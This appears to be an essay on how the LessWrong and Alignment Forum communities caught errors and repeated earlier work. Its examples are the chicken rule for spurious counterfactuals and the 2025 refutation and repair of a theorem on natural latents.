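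*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposed a solution based on a comment that its author remembered but could no longer find. The agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate an action, it imagines a copy of itself that takes that action at the decision with the current number and otherwise behaves normally. It then chooses the action whose copy does best. This is close to Wei Dai's substitution of 2009. A commenter objected that the proposal reintroduces a clean boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky had told Wei Dai that the real world has no such boundary.

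Commenters in the same thread raised two other ideas from the group without mentioning their history. One proposed that an agent should immediately do something else if it ever proves what it will do, which is the chicken rule when there are two actions. Another's "favorite solution" was an agent that compares the lower bounds it can prove on each action's payoff, the method of the January 2012 post on rational utilities. The thread's author also asserted, without anyone asking for a proof, that a spurious proof becomes more likely to turn up first as the world gets more complicated. orthonormal had asked in 2012 whether an ordinary search could go wrong in this way, and Slepnev had not known.

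In *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong member passed the agent to the world program as an input. The agent could then replace itself with a copy that always returns 5 and look for proofs of what the world would pay that copy. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the copy does not search for proofs. The author could not find anyone else discussing the approach and was not certain the problem was still open. He had noticed one weakness, which involves an opponent that cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. A copy with a fixed move gives that opponent no reason to cooperate, so the agent defects. When a commenter objected that this was basically causal decision theory, the author answered that he had only wanted to get the easiest case right.

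The clearest rediscovery came in 2023, when a LessWrong member described an agent that searches proofs in order of length for what each action yields. If it finds a proof that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once. The author based this on a trick by the logician J. Barkley Rosser and believed it was new. He knew of random exploration as the usual remedy. Nesov replied that the group had used the chicken rule since 2011, that the provability-logic version did not need it, and that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length made an oracle unnecessary. The author added a notice at the top of his post but left the post up because he liked his presentation.

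His post also suggested that the agent could search slightly further for proofs about its own action, for instance 100 steps past the first useful result. According to Nesov's 2012 calculation, a fixed margin is not enough, because the search may have to run to more than twice the length of the genuine proof. The author admitted that he had not known how far to search and was glad to be pointed to a paper on the question.

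| Later idea | Earlier version | Did anybody in the thread mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate copies that take a fixed action | Wei Dai's substitution, 2009 | No, but the author recalled a lost comment |
| Do something else after proving what you will do | Chicken rule, 2011 | No |
| Compare what each action provably yields at least | Rational-utilities agent, January 2012 | No |
| Pass the agent to the world as an input | Causal surgery and substitution, 2009 | A commenter recognized causal decision theory |
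| Take any action you prove you won't take | Chicken rule, 2011 | Yes, Nesov |

The mistake in the 2023 thread was corrected only because one of the chicken rule's two inventors still read the site. He did not step in on the other threads. LessWrong's archive kept all the old posts, and its page on *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines the problem, but the people who needed the solutions did not know what to search for because the name "chicken rule" doesn't suggest proofs or counterfactuals.

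### A theorem about natural latents

The best documented recent correction concerns work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on how different minds might arrive at the same concepts. They call a variable a natural latent if it has two properties, mediation and redundancy. The shared temperature of two containers of gas is an example. Once somebody knows the temperature, they learn nothing more about one container by measuring the other (mediation), and they can work out the temperature from either container alone (redundancy). If two agents make the same predictions and both use natural latents, their latents contain about the same information.

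Natural latents can be deterministic, meaning fixed by the data, or stochastic, meaning they may include some randomness. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, there is a deterministic one of comparable quality, and offered a bounty for a proof. Four months later they announced that they had found one themselves, which they published on 22 August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One commenter called it "fantastic", and it has 127 points on LessWrong.

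The proof relied on a result they set out separately in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The result concerns two sets of data, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. The construction replaces Λ with a new variable drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Because the new variable depends only on X₂, X₂ alone predicts it as well as possible. According to the theorem, X₁ alone predicts it nearly as well. If the original latent misses each redundancy condition by at most ε, the new one misses by at most 9ε. The error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, roughly how much worse predictions become when one probability distribution is used to predict data from another.

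They argued in three steps:

1. Dilute the latent. With a small probability it keeps its value, and otherwise it becomes a constant that carries no information. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors holds for all errors.
2. For tiny errors, the KL divergence is almost exactly twice the square of an ordinary distance between the distributions.
3. Three short distances, each corresponding to an error of at most ε, connect the start to the end. The total distance is at most three times as long, and its square at most nine times as large.

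Jeremy Gillen reported in a comment that he and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake in step 2. The approximation works only if the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome, and diluting doesn't change that ratio. For example, if one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.4, diluting both a thousandfold produces 0.0001 and 0.0004. The difference is now tiny, but the second probability is still four times the first.

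He also supplied a counterexample to the theorem, with an error more than ten times the original where the theorem allowed nine.

Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexample in public and added numbered updates below the comment. At first they thought the neglected term might vanish, because the formula multiplies it by a probability that goes to zero. By the next update they were "more convinced of the issue". They then changed the numbers in the counterexample and found that the ratio could grow without limit, so a larger constant could not fix the result. They soon estimated a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw. They had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and had dismissed them as rounding errors. The finders had initially done the same, and one of them spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. A program that does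 algebra with exact symbols instead of rounded numbers settled the matter.

Harwood and Gillen recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had planned to try for the bounty, and turned to studying the published proof when the bounty closed. They worked through it for about 20 hours before they found the flaw, then spent several days making sure. According to Lorell's later account, the post on resampling had been public for about six weeks by then.

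### The repair, and the part language models played

Wentworth and Lorell next conjectured a more general rule about how errors add up when one imposes several such conditions in turn. Lorell soon refuted its most general form with a numerical test. For the two redundancy conditions, though, they found a proof "after some back and forth last night with an LLM" that the error from imposing both in turn is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. The proof takes a few lines and uses standard inequalities. It does not restore the original theorem, because it measures the error from a different starting point.

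On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a fuller repair in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, crediting Gillen and Harwood with showing that the earlier theorem was wrong. The repair measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root behaves like an ordinary distance, so step 3 of the old argument works directly, without diluting anything. The new latent's errors are at most five times the sum of the original ones, and the result also covers mediation. Lorell was not sure that this was the right measure for the rest of the theory. A commenter suggested that the old measure, KL divergence, had failed because it barely penalizes cases that are very unlikely under one distribution but not the other, and resampling can make those cases matter.

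Another reader remembered the earlier counterexample and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for one against the new theorem, but it found none. The reader admitted to not having read the code. This was a sensible warning not to rely on it, because the first program tests four distributions and then prints that all examples verify the theorem, whatever the individual checks find. A later program searched more actively, and Lorell ran his own tests on small cases, but none of this checks the proof. People found the error, exact algebra confirmed it, and a language model helped with part of the repair.

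The larger theorem remained unproved for some time. Harwood and Gillen kept working on it after the refutation and found no counterexample in a week of searching. Wentworth and Lorell's original post now opens with a note that one step was invalid and a link to a new proof from a year later.

They had also refuted their own ideas before. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024), posted on 7 June, gives a counterexample to the hope that two agents with *almost* the same predictions would have matching natural latents. It grew out of a counterexample to a different claim in an earlier thread. A commenter doubted that realistic agents would differ in the required way. A month later, the post was updated with a proof that one particular latent, built by resampling, always carries over from one agent to the other, though with a bound described there as mediocre.

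### Reasons to think the practice survived

The 2025 correction shared nearly all the features that made the earlier ones work. The claim was a theorem in separate steps, and readers outside the project could identify the step that failed. Wentworth and Lorell investigated instead of defending themselves, gave credit by name, and attached the correction to the original posts. They marked their mistake as openly as Slepnev had in 2011, when he struck out one word and thanked Misha, although theirs was much more consequential.

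A smaller correction came up in a discussion of the provability-logic agent, after somebody wrote that its design makes spurious implications unprovable. A commenter noticed that this is not quite true. If the agent checks the best action first, it can prove that it will take that action, and can then prove anything about the others. This does no harm, since the agent is already taking the best action.

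The later forums also fixed a fault of the earlier arrangement, in which members of the workshop list knew of objections that other readers could not look up. From 2014, much of that work was on a site anyone could read, and the move to the Alignment Forum in 2018 preserved it.

### Reasons to think it did not

Claims that anyone could refute make up a smaller share of the later discussion. The Alignment Forum's team deliberately widened its scope, and its question page describes discussion ranging "from technical models of agency to the strategic landscape". Of the three top-voted posts named there, only "Embedded Agents" belongs to the field in which the five-and-ten problem arose. This is little evidence about the absolute number of proofs, because a larger forum could contain as many as before.

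Posts may also have received less attention. According to the same page, there were about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in nearly three years, an average of 4.5 comments per post. Slepnev's post on spurious proofs drew 43, but that thread was unusually active, and the later count probably leaves out comments that stayed on LessWrong. One of the first users of MIRI's forum had expected mathematical posts to get slow replies, since people need time to read them, and asked writers not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be reading.

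The Alignment Forum's restricted membership probably matters less than it first appears, because outsiders can still reply on LessWrong, where Gillen and Harwood's correction took place. But an outsider's reply may never appear on the Alignment Forum, so people who read only that site could miss it.

Some of the work moved off the forums. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory, collaborators developed the theory largely through unpublished dialogue. Soares and Fallenstein took the question of logical counterfactuals to a conference in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Schwarz objected to functional decision theory in a referee report that would normally have stayed private. A new journal for alignment research, which its founders describe in *An Alignment Journal*, will have an editorial board. But the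 original group also worked out several of its best ideas by email, so privacy does not distinguish the later period very well. Papers also do not always take work away from the forums. Wentworth and Lorell wrote a conference paper on natural latents, judged it "mediocre", and posted a thorough revision on the Alignment Forum as *Natural Latents*.

The series of rediscoveries is the strongest evidence against continuity. A few members of the original group knew every earlier attempt and could point out when an idea had already been tried. Later readers often had only the archive. They could check an argument in front of them, but they repeated earlier work because they didn't recognize it.

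### What a fair comparison would count

Counting successful corrections would favour the period that had more posts or that historians had searched harder. A fair comparison would use the share of errors that readers caught. Measuring that share would require a random sample of formal claims from each period, including those nobody questioned, and people to check each claim from scratch without knowing what commenters had said.

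The checkers would have to record how long each correction took, and allow no more time for correcting later claims than earlier ones. They would also need to measure how hard each mistake was to find. Drescher's 2009 objection is four lines long, while Harwood and Gillen needed 20 hours to find a mistake in one step of a long proof, so a correction that took six weeks in 2025 may reflect better checking than one that took a day in 2009.

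The time readers spend also matters, since four or five commenters who study every line might find more errors than a thousand people who vote. The 127 points on the flawed proof are no evidence that many readers had checked it. Private messages are harder to account for, because participants from both periods would have to go through their old emails, and for the workshop list that means finding people who still have them.

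Finally, someone would have to count how often a thread proposed an idea already on the site, and how often anyone noticed. Noticing a repeated idea is a different skill from catching an invalid step, and a forum could get better at one while getting worse at the other.
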